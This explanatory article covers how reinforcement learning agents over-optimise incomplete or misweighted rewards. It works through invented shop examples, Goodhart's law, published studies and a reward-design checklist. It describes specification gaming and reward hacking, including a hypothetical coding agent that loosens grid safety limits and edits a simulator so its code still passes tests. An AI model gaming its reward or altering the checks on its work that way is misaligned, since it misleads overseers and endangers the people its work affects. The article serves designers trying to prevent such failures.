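# How Commercial Reinforcement Learning Agents Over-Optimise Unbalanced Rewards, and How Designers Can Prevent It

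## Rewards, proxies and what can be left out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the results of its own actions, without being given a list of correct answers. The program receives a number, called the reward, and over many rounds shifts towards whatever behaviour earns the highest total. Companies use the method for frequent decisions with delayed effects, such as which video to suggest, how much to bid for an advertisement or how many units to reorder. The reward usually comes from something the company already counts, such as clicks, sales or opened messages. If the reward leaves out the harms and expenses that should limit this quantity, the program keeps raising it after further increases have stopped benefiting the company.

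### Agent, policy and return

An online shop might have an app that sends notifications to customers' phones. Each time a message is ready, a program called the agent chooses one of two actions, send or drop. The state is the information the agent has at that moment: the hour, the customer's last purchase and the number of messages she has had this week. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means changing that rule. After each action the agent receives a reward, say 1 if the customer opens the message and 0 if she does not. Textbooks such as *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) use s for state, a for action, r for reward and π for policy.

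Training aims at a high long-run total, the return, and usually gives later rewards less weight than early ones:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. If it is too low, the trained agent can all but ignore a delayed loss, even one that the engineer has included in the reward. Suppose too many messages lead a customer to delete the app thirty days later. That loss counts for about 4 per cent of its size with γ = 0.9 per day, and about 74 per cent with γ = 0.99.

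The reason to use reinforcement learning is that actions have delayed effects. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) recommends it only where a firm's present actions change the situations it will face later and where rewards are delayed. Today's message affects how the customer receives tomorrow's. If it didn't, a simple forecast of who will click would be enough.

### A reward is a weighted sum

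The shop counts many things: opens, purchases, messages sent, customers who switch notifications off. The usual way to make one reward out of them is to multiply each metric by a weight and add up the results:

R = w·M = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + w₃M₃ + …

*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a platform that Facebook built on this plan and used for notifications, among other things. The logs store the metrics, and the engineer supplies the weights when training starts, so the engineer can try a different reward by changing the weights, without collecting new data.

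When the reward is written this way, an omitted metric is easy to spot. Its weight is zero, so the agent can push it up or down without affecting its return. Omissions are harder to see when nobody records the quantity, because the engineer cannot give it a weight. For example, the shop can log that a customer has muted the app, but not that a customer who leaves notifications on thinks a little less of the shop every morning.

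The *true objective* is everything the shop wants from the agent, whether or not anyone has written it down or measured it. The *proxy reward* is the measurable number used in its place to train the agent.

### Three faults

A proxy reward can lack a term, give a term the wrong weight, or use a measure that can be faked. An example with invented figures shows the first two faults. If a shop messages a customer every day, she opens 3 of the week's 7 messages. If it messages her only on the two most promising days, she opens 1.6 of the 2 on average. Each message loses the shop goodwill worth 0.4 of an open.

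| Reward for the week | Write every day | Write twice |
|---|---|---|
| Opens only | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Opens, less 0.1 per message | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Opens, less 0.4 per message (the true objective) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

When the reward counts only opens, daily messaging scores much higher, even though it is the worse policy. This reward is *under-specified* because it omits the cost of messages. In the middle row, the engineer includes the cost but sets it at a quarter of its true size. No term is missing, but the agent still sends a message every day, as it would at any cost below 0.28 per message. Both rewards are *unbalanced* because too little offsets the gain from sending more messages.

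Now let the agent choose the wording as well. Nearly everyone opens a message headed "Problem with your order", and an open then tells the shop very little about interest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which deals with systems trained on people's stated preferences, has a compact way to write a measure of this sort:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is real quality, s is a feature that earns reward without adding to quality, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on q. Even with a high α, a lower-quality message can earn more reward. At α = 0.8, an honest message with q = 0.5 and s = 0 scores 0.40, while an alarming one with q = 0.3 and s = 1 scores 0.44, so the agent learns to send the alarming one.

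*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) classifies faults differently, separating misweighting from two faults of measurement. An "ontological" fault uses a different measure of the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time. A fault of scope measures too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and the congestion moves to local streets. The paper has no separate category for missing terms, and classes a simulated pandemic policy whose reward ignores political cost as "ontological". Pan and colleagues deliberately built nine faulty rewards, of which five led to a fall in the true reward and four did not. A fault in the formula is therefore a reason to test the agent, since the fault alone does not show how the agent will behave.

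### Doing too much, and scoring without doing

Daily messages and false alarms both serve the customer badly, but they are different failures. Daily messages are a case of *over-optimisation*, which means doing the rewarded thing too much. The customer's opens are genuine and the first few messages were welcome, but the quantity does harm. False alarms exploit a *loophole*, which means they collect the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. The two failures need different fixes. A penalty for each message discourages an agent from writing too often, but it does little about false alarms, since an agent limited to two messages a week can make both of them false alarms.

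The standard example of a loophole comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect performance in the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark on that assumption. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

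The boat is a less clear example of a loophole than its fame suggests. It did hit the targets, so by the written reward it simply did too much of what was rewarded. Its behaviour looks like a loophole only when compared with the race the designers had in mind. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives a clearer example. A robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

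Krakovna and colleagues attribute the boat's circling to badly designed "reward shaping", the practice of adding rewards for steps towards a goal. Van Roy (2025) describes the general mistake of rewarding a means as though it were an end in his lecture notes, *Reward Learning*. In his example, the agent can reach a large prize only through a middle state that carries a penalty, and must then wait a very long time before the next attempt. If the designer attaches even a small reward to the middle state, and the prize is big enough and the wait long enough, the highest-scoring policy is to enter that state and stay there, although no policy is worse under the true reward. The example is relevant to the shop because an opened message is also only a step towards something else.

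### Goodhart's law and the names for the problem

Economists and computer scientists sum up much of this in Goodhart's law, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives in its common form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Opens were a fair sign of interest while nobody was trying to increase them. Once an agent works to raise them, it looks for every way to do so, including ways that have nothing to do with interest and were too rare in the old data to matter. People do the same. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* mentions universities that turned away their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings. But the law is a rule of thumb, and we can't use it to work out how far one can optimise a given measure before it fails.

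The research literature uses three overlapping terms for what goes wrong, and their meanings can vary between papers.

*Reward misspecification* is a fault in the reward itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* uses the term whenever the proxy ranks options differently from the true objective. By this definition, the shop's opens-only reward is misspecified because it ranks daily messages above twice-weekly ones.

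The resulting behaviour is *specification gaming*, which Krakovna and colleagues define as meeting the literal objective without achieving the intended result. The boat, the block and the false alarm are all examples.

*Reward hacking* is the most loosely used of the three terms. Pan and colleagues use it for the gaming of misspecified rewards, which is the same as specification gaming. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports a stricter, formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which optimising the proxy must lower expected performance on the true reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a weaker definition, which requires only one combination of state and action for which the proxy far exceeds the true reward. A reward can meet that condition before any agent has learned from it. So the claim that a system "hacks its reward"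 may mean that it games a misspecified reward, that optimising the proxy has measurably lowered true performance, or only that the proxy far overstates the true reward somewhere. Under the definition by Skalse and colleagues, over-messaging counts as reward hacking if it leaves the shop worse off, even if the agent uses no trick.

### Where companies use reinforcement learning

There are fewer well-documented commercial uses than one might expect from the volume of research. Rawat reviews the main ones and finds that companies usually use the learning agent for one narrow component of an existing system and leave the rest in place.

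| Use | What the agent controls | Main measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation (YouTube) | One of several lists of candidate videos, which a separate model then ranks | Time spent watching |
| Notifications (Facebook) | Send or drop | Interactions and activity, less a charge for sending |
| Advertising bids (Meta) | A couple of dozen settings in an existing bidding formula | Value of the auctions won |
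| Pricing (Tmall, Alibaba's shopping platform) | The price of each product | Revenue per visitor |
| Inventory (Alibaba) | The size of each order | Days out of stock and days that goods sit unsold |
| Cooling (two commercial buildings) | Targets for the existing controllers, and which equipment runs | Energy used, within comfort limits |
| Language models (OpenAI's InstructGPT, 2022) | The model's answers, during training | A score from a second model fitted to human comparisons |

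The measured gains are mostly small, because the agents are compared with systems that engineers had already tuned for years. One change to YouTube's learning method raised watch time by 0.85 per cent. Meta's bidding agent improved the platform's performance measure by 0.16 and 0.17 per cent in two one-week tests, each covering about fifty billion advertisement views. Gains were larger in cooling, where energy savings were 9 and 13 per cent at the two sites. Companies also have a financial motive for keeping the agent's role small. Rawat notes that in live advertising auctions, even a slightly inferior bidding policy can lose millions of dollars within hours.

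A narrow role limits the damage a bad reward can do but does not improve the reward, and the cases in the table differ a good deal in their rewards. Alibaba's inventory agent is penalised for both empty shelves and unsold goods, and ordering more stock reduces the first but increases the second. The company weights the two so that cutting the share of days out of stock by one percentage point is worth about as much as cutting storage time by two days, so ordering more soon stops improving the reward. YouTube's published experiments centre on watch time, and Rawat points out that they report no explicit guardrails for safety, quality or diversity. YouTube may well have had such checks elsewhere in its system, but the published record does not show whether it did.

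Language models fit the pattern least well. The reward acts on the whole model before release, and afterwards the model runs with whatever habits the reward has given it. Rewards have also become more varied since InstructGPT. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists human judgements, labels produced by other AI systems, and programs that check answers automatically, and each is a proxy with its own weaknesses.

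Nearly all of this evidence comes from a few very large firms, including Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. According to Rawat, many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or replays of old data. Few sources document how smaller companies write their rewards or what they leave out of them.

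## Why optimising an incomplete reward first helps and then harms

The shop's first few messages each week were welcome, but the later ones did harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) explain this pattern mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Time, money and attention are limited, so when an agent uses them to raise the quantities in its reward, less remains to support the quantities left out. At first the agent gains a lot and gives up little. Each further gain then requires giving up more, until the agent destroys more value than it adds.

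### A model with a fixed budget

The model represents the state of the world as L numbers, called attributes, and people want each to be higher. The true objective is a utility function that rises with every attribute. The designer cannot write all of them into the reward, so the reward depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. A resource limit forces trade-offs, because raising any attribute uses some of the resource and lowering it frees some. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The agent moves step by step through the states that the limit allows and eventually maximises the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the agent learns, so their results apply to any method that eventually reaches this maximum.

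Their example is a system that recommends videos, articles or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D):

utility = A + B + C + D, where A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The limit represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers therefore reward only A + B.

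The table below uses an illustrative path and starting point that are not from the paper. All floors are zero, and the agent always uses the whole budget. It keeps A and B both equal to x, which leaves C and D at √(50 − x²) each. It starts at x = 1, where the feed is varied but earns little.

| x (A and B each) | C and D each | Reward, A + B | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
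| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises with each row of the table, but utility rises to 20 and then falls to 14.1, below its starting value. Utility falls because the budget squares each attribute, so each extra unit of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last. At x = 1, a small increase in revenue reduces diversity by only a seventh as much. At x = 5 it reduces diversity by the same amount, and at x = 7 by seven times as much. No feasible state has a utility above 20, so the agent reaches the best state and then moves past it, because its reward can still rise from 10 to 14.1.

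Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the early gain occurs. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility it adds per unit of resource it uses. At x = 1, the sensitivity of A and B is 1/2, and the sensitivity of C and D is 1/14. If the reward covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities and the agent wastes no resources, a small enough increase in the reward always raises utility too. The early gain therefore depends on the starting point. At x = 6, diversity and well-being (C and D) already have the higher sensitivity, so any further increase in A + B along this path lowers utility. A company that has tuned its feed for revenue for years may be in this position before it trains its first agent.

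### How far the loss can go

If the agent settles in a state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its floor there (Theorem 1 in the paper). To prove this, suppose the agent has settled while diversity is still above its floor. It could lower diversity slightly and spend the freed resource on revenue. The reward would rise, because it counts revenue and ignores diversity. The agent therefore had not reached the highest reward and would not have settled there. The same argument applies to every missing attribute.

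Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the outcome may be tolerable even with a missing attribute at its floor. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which it is not. The theorem requires that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is *compact*, meaning that it has a limited extent and includes its own edges. So changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, for any chosen level of utility, maximising the reward must eventually bring utility down to that level or below it if a missing attribute has a low enough floor.

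The proof builds on the previous one. Because the set of acceptable states is compact, one state in it has the highest reward of the set. From that state, the agent can still raise the reward by taking a little from an attribute missing from the reward and using it to increase a rewarded one. The highest possible reward therefore lies outside the set, and the agent ends up there too.

Compactness fails when one attribute can be traded for another at a constant rate. Suppose utility is A + C, where A is revenue and C is diversity, and the budget is A + C ≤ 10. The agent can push revenue up to a million and diversity down to almost minus a million, and utility will still be 10. Compactness holds when returns diminish or each further gain uses more of the budget, which fairly describes most things a shop might reward. For example, the tenth message of the week wins fewer purchases than the first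 and annoys the customer more.

An unlimited loss also requires an attribute that can fall without limit, and few commercial quantities can. For example, a customer can delete the app only once. The loss is limited even in the recommendation example, because the budget uses squared values. A diversity of −3 would use as much of the budget as a diversity of 3, so the agent gains nothing by going below zero. For a typical company, the rise and fall in the table is a better guide than the theorem's worst case.

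### What happens as agents improve

The agent in the model always reaches the highest reward. Real agents often fall short, and Pan and colleagues studied what happens as they get better. They tested their nine faulty rewards in four simulators. In the first, the agent drives a few of the cars on a highway. In the second, which is based on data from Austin, Texas, it adjusts a city's COVID-19 restrictions daily across five levels. In the third, it plays Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river, and in the fourth, it doses insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes. Within each simulator, they varied the size of the neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000 and scored the resulting policies on the true reward.

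| Simulator | Fault in the reward | Did true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No | No |
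| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Agents with larger networks tended to earn more of the proxy reward and less of the true one. In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a particular network size, where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. When the proxy reward was average speed, agents with smaller networks merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly. Those with larger networks stopped their car on the ramp and stayed there. Cars on the highway far outnumbered those waiting to join, so average speed rose, but average commuting time also rose because the people on the ramp were stuck. An engineer who tried only the smaller networks would have seen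 a sensible policy and missed the problem.

The insulin agent declined more gradually. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin, and at $0.32 a unit the extra insulin cost more than it saved in emergency visits at $1,350 each. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they define the true objective for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, though a richer patient might well choose the larger network.

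Factors other than network size also affected the true reward. In Riverraid, when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. More frequent COVID-19 testing, which gave the agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect, and neither of these last two declines would have been visible from the proxy alone.

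Pan and colleagues also found that the proxy usually had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, even where optimising the proxy did harm, so most of the harmful proxies had not been poor measures from the start. Only average speed had a negative correlation. Correlation was still somewhat informative, since the most closely correlated proxies did no harm and the negatively correlated one did the most. But if a company finds that clicks and satisfaction correlate well in its old data, it still knows little about how a better agent will affect satisfaction.

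These results all come from simulators, and the nine rewards were hand-picked, so the fact that five were harmful does not show how often commercial rewards fail.

### Four ways for a good measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure covered by Goodhart's law, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) summarises each in a line.

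*Regressional* Goodhart comes from the gap between the measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Height is imperfectly correlated with ability, so the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. The team still does better than it would by picking at random. This is the mildest variety of Goodhart, and ordinary statistics can correct for it by discounting the highest scores.

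In *extremal* Goodhart, the relationship between the measure and the goal changes at extreme values. This is harder to foresee because the data come from the ordinary range. In the recommendation example, A + B and utility rise together up to x = 5, then diverge. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman et al., 2023) describes it as common for the true reward to rise and then fall as an agent optimises a proxy.

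*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal share a cause but neither causes the other. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, imagine a scoring model that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Optimising the score then makes answers longer but no better. Similarly, customers who keep notifications on may buy more because they already like the shop. Hiding the off switch would keep more customers on notifications without making them buy more.

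*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when someone games the measure, such as a seller paying for fake clicks. Gao, Schulman and Hilton apply the term to a policy that manipulates its own score.

### Why almost every proxy can mislead

A designer might still hope to find a simplified reward that has no turning point. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how rarely one exists. Write J₁(π) for the long-run reward that policy π can expect under the proxy, and J₂(π) for the same quantity under the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

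J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then improves the proxy and worsens the true result. If this is not the case for any two policies, the proxy and true rewards are an *unhackable* pair. The shop's opens-only reward is hackable, because moving from two messages a week to seven raises opens and lowers the true total.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward leaves out only the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because any choice of rooms that scores higher than another is at least as good for the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. Whether a reward can safely ignore differences in value depends on how large they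 are. A reward of 1 per room is safe if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because the owner would then prefer the kitchen alone to the other two rooms, which score higher.

Even the safe version depends on the robot making the same choice every day. If its choices can vary, it could follow either of two routines. In the first, it cleans the attic on six days out of ten and does nothing else. In the second, it cleans the attic on five days out of ten and the kitchen every day. With the kitchen left out of the reward, the first routine scores 0.6 a day and the second 0.5, but the owner gets 0.6 a day from the first and 1.5 from the second.

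More generally, once the agent may randomise freely, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is constant and so gives the agent nothing to learn. The argument is simplest for an agent that can choose a policy at random at the start and then stick to it. An unhackable pair of rewards must share a best policy and a worst one. Suppose the agent follows the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the expected total under each reward rises steadily from its minimum to its maximum. Any other policy π therefore matches one mixture under the proxy, at λ = α, and one under the true reward, at λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than π under one reward and lower under the other, so the pair is hackable. If α and β are equal for every policy, the two rewards give the same ranking. Skalse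 and colleagues extend the result to agents that randomise at each step, and show that it still holds when only policies close to the best proxy score are considered.

If the agent instead chooses from a finite list of policies with real differences between them, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither matches the true ranking exactly nor scores every policy the same. A proxy that differs from the true reward only by ignoring some of its distinctions is harder to find, and for some true rewards none exists. A short list is also easier to check. A company choosing between five finished policies can audit all five carefully and compare the results with the proxy's ranking, but it could never do this for every policy an agent might learn.

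Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict, arguably too strict. It counts a pair as hackable even if no agent would ever find the offending policy, and they stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to cause harm. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the standard for an unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive" and want a threshold for harm. In their definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out formally, the proxy must first correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the company's existing one. Reward hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. This comparison is more useful to a company, because its practical alternative to a new agent is usually its existing system. By this threshold,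 the recommender that falls from 16 to 14.1 has failed, while one that ended at 17 would have passed despite missing the best state.

### How much a designer would have to specify

A more capable agent searches more of the possible policies, so it has more chances to find a harmful one that scores well. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and maximises its reward perfectly. They focus on rewards that score only outcomes, such as sales or clicks, regardless of how the agent produced them.

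They compare two kinds of ignorance. A policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of the designer's wishes is useless and mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. An expert agent that maximises a random reward does far worse, because it has the skill to rearrange the world towards an arbitrary end. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V somewhere between these two. They then prove a lower limit on the information, in bits, that the reward must contain about the true objective if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

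bits ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

Here v is the average value of maximising a random reward, plus half its standard deviation, and p is the chance that an expert agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The part in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become harder to distinguish from the rest. Dividing by p raises the requirement, because a given safe outcome may be unattainable and the designer has to supply alternatives.

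The result depends on the inputs. With V = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, the formula gives about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which any company could supply. Marklund and colleagues expect far more extreme values. For a coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. They guess that describing one might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to list millions or billions of them, but nobody has measured either quantity. The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one blackout is bad doesn't help the agent judge a nearly identical one. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the designer would still have to supply a lot of information, as long as similar outcomes are about equally attainable.

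Their example of a dangerous case is hypothetical but close to commercial practice. An electricity company gives a coding agent control of its grid software and rewards it for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, so there are fewer shutdowns, and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. A less able agent would struggle to get a code change accepted, so it would leave the grid as it was.

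Capability here includes what the agent can access as well as how well it learns. An agent that can only send or drop a message cannot edit the log of opened messages, however long it trains. The narrow roles that Rawat found in commercial systems keep most of today's agents far from meeting the theorem's conditions. An agent with write access to a company's code is closer to meeting them.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer can supply, optimising some proxy reward by some limited amount will do better than the ignorant policy, provided the ignorant policies are not all equally good. They limit optimisation by penalising the agent for departing from its starting policy. The theorem guarantees that a suitable amount exists but gives no method for finding it.

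### When an incomplete reward still helps

Several of the conditions behind these results can fail in practice, and an incomplete reward may then do lasting good. One condition is that the rewarded and omitted quantities conflict. In one version of Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's own score as the true reward. Larger networks shot less but survived much longer and earned points for every checkpoint they passed, so both rewards rose together. Some agents, however, found a bug that kept the plane parked at the start of the level. Similarly, if a recommender is bad at matching people with videos, better matches can raise both revenue and well-being until the easy improvements run out and trade-offs begin.

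The final utility also depends on how much of the objective the reward covers. In the recommendation example, the agent starts at a utility of 16, and the best possible is 20. Rewarding it for three of the four attributes raises utility to 17.3, but rewarding it for any two lowers utility to 14.1, and rewarding it for only one lowers utility to 10.

High floors can work as well as a fuller reward. Suppose the recommender must keep diversity and well-being at 1 or above. An agent rewarded for A + B then ends at 16, where it began. With a floor of 4 it ends at 19.7, and with a floor of 5 it reaches the full 20. Floors above 5 reduce the result, and a floor of 7 prevents any decline in diversity or well-being, so the agent can't improve on its starting point. Sometimes a law, a contract or another part of the system already sets a floor. Otherwise, the designer has to add one.

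For regressional failures, the kind of error matters more than its average size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a measure as the goal plus an error, and proves that the effect of optimising the measure depends on how common very large errors are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses cases in which the error is related to the goal. If both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, selecting ever higher scores keeps raising the goal. For example, if the goal has a variance of 4, the error has a variance of 1 and the two are unrelated, the goal rises by about 0.8 for each extra point on the measure. But the correlation between the goal and the measure shrinks towards zero among the top scores, so a company tracking it could wrongly conclude that its measure had stopped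 working.

Rare but enormous errors change the result. Most accounts with thousands of clicks a day are probably automated, so a very high score is evidence of an error and only weak evidence of interest. If the error is unrelated to the goal, selecting for even higher scores becomes useless. If large errors tend to come with low values of the goal, as in one case that Majka and El-Mhamdi construct, further selection drives the goal towards its minimum. Before rewarding a measure, an analyst should find out what produced its most extreme values.

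Finally, the agent may be too weak to do the damage. In the recommendation example, utility stays above its starting value of 16 until x = 7, when the agent has collected 14 of the 14.1 points of reward available. The whole net loss comes from the last one per cent of the reward. A mediocre agent, or one that an engineer stopped early, would never get that far. But companies replace their models with better ones, and an unchanged reward that did no harm with the old model can start doing harm with the new one.

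## Turning a business goal into a reward

A designer can catch many omissions from a reward before training by following four steps. The designer first lists what the company, its customers and outsiders could gain or lose, then marks each item as measured, measurable only later, or unmeasured. The third step is to choose the reward, and the fourth is to ask what a perfect optimiser of that reward would do. Suppose an agent sets the discount on one product for 1,000 shoppers. The price is 100 and each unit costs the shop 60. All figures for this shop are invented.

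### Listing gains and losses

| Who is affected | Gain or loss | Can the shop measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Units sold, revenue, cost of goods | Measured |
| Company | Later full-price sales lost because shoppers now wait for discounts | Measurable late |
| Customers | Money saved | Measured |
| Customers | Annoyance at paying full price the day before a discount | Unmeasured |
| Outsiders | Trade lost by smaller shops nearby | Unmeasured |

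*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives a long list of stakeholders for a self-driving car, including passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators. The weight each deserves may vary by region.

Designers can easily forget outsiders because outsiders can react to the agent in ways the designers never modelled. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) gives the example of a news recommender rewarded for clicks. Its designers treat the supply of articles as fixed, but editors notice which headlines do well and start writing clickbait. The Center proposes that designers write a Reward Report, recording the system's purpose and its likely effects on different groups, and keep a log of later changes in it.

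If the return only counts rewards up to the end of the week, the agent will ignore sales lost the following month, much as it would with a low discount factor. The designer can lengthen the period or subtract an estimate of the future loss from the reward at the time of sale.

### Choosing the reward and optimising it on paper

There are only five possible discounts, so the designer can work out which one a perfect optimiser would choose. The highest figure in each column is in bold.

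| Discount | Sales | Revenue | Margin | Margin, less 3 per discounted sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 4,000 | **4,000** |
| 10 | 140 | 12,600 | **4,200** | 3,780 |
| 20 | 180 | 14,400 | 3,600 | 3,060 |
| 30 | 210 | **14,700** | 2,100 | 1,470 |
| 40 | **230** | 13,800 | 0 | −690 |

Each term missing from the shop's reward changes which discount the agent chooses. An agent rewarded for units sold offers 40 off, and the shop sells 230 units at cost. An agent rewarded for revenue offers 30 off, and one rewarded for margin offers 10 off. But each discounted sale also costs the shop 3 in later full-price business, and when the reward includes that loss, the best choice is no discount.

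As in the recommendation example, the last gains in the reward do the most harm. Raising the discount from 20 to 30 increases revenue by 2 per cent but cuts margin by 42 per cent.

The later loss is the hardest figure to obtain, because the shop would have to withhold discounts from some shoppers for months and compare what they buy with what other shoppers buy. But the shop may only need to know whether the loss exceeds about 1.43 per sale. A discount of 10 earns 200 more than no discount, spread over 140 sales, so a loss above that amount would make the discount not worthwhile.

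Adding up different kinds of gain and loss requires a common unit. Knox and colleagues suggest money, with the reward equal to the expected change in net profit across everyone affected. Some of the necessary prices already exist. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which lets an analyst price a small change in the risk of death.

Even with a common unit, the company has to decide whose money counts. Suppose the shop gives full weight to the savings of the 100 shoppers who would have bought at full price anyway. At 20 off, they save 2,000 between them, which brings the total in the last column to 5,060 and makes 20 the best discount. A company that cares only about its own profit would choose 0. Nobody can calculate which of these is the true objective, so someone with the authority to choose should do so before the engineer writes the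 reward.

### Checking the reward against human judgement

Knox and colleagues developed eight "sanity checks" for a reward while reviewing 19 papers on self-driving cars. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, and failing any of the last four is a warning that it might. The examples below apply the checks to the shop.

| What to look for | How it could arise in the discount agent |
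|---|---|
| Rewarding a method in place of a result | A bonus for every coupon a shopper opens |
| A ranking of outcomes that people would reject | 230 sales at cost score more than 100 profitable ones |
| The wrong attitude to risk | The agent gives away margin for a tiny chance of a new buyer |
| A loophole the agent can learn | It splits one order into three, and each part counts as a sale |
| A missing outcome | Later full-price sales |
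| An outcome counted twice | A charge for lost later business plus a penalty for fewer repeat purchases |
| A reward tuned by trial and error | The engineer adjusts weights until one agent's discounts look sensible |
| An incomplete description | Nobody writes down the period over which rewards add up |

The second check is the most useful for its cost. People are bad at giving outcomes consistent scores, but they can often say at once which of two is better. The designer picks such a pair and calculates the reward for each. For a car, Knox and colleagues compared staying parked with driving halfway to the destination and crashing. They could do the calculation for nine published rewards, and seven of them scored the crash higher. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where crashes matter less.)

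For the shop, the designer might compare 100 sales at full price with 230 sales at 40 off. Anyone who works there would choose the first, which earns a margin of 4,000, over the second, which earns none. The sales reward gives 100 and 230, and the revenue reward gives 10,000 and 13,800, so both rank the wrong outcome higher. The margin reward ranks them correctly, but it still leaves out the later loss from customers who learn to wait for discounts. To catch that omission, the designer could, for example, compare two months with the same margin, where customers have started waiting for discounts in only one. People would prefer the other month, but the margin reward scores both the same. Passing one comparison is therefore little evidence that a reward will rank other outcomes correctly.

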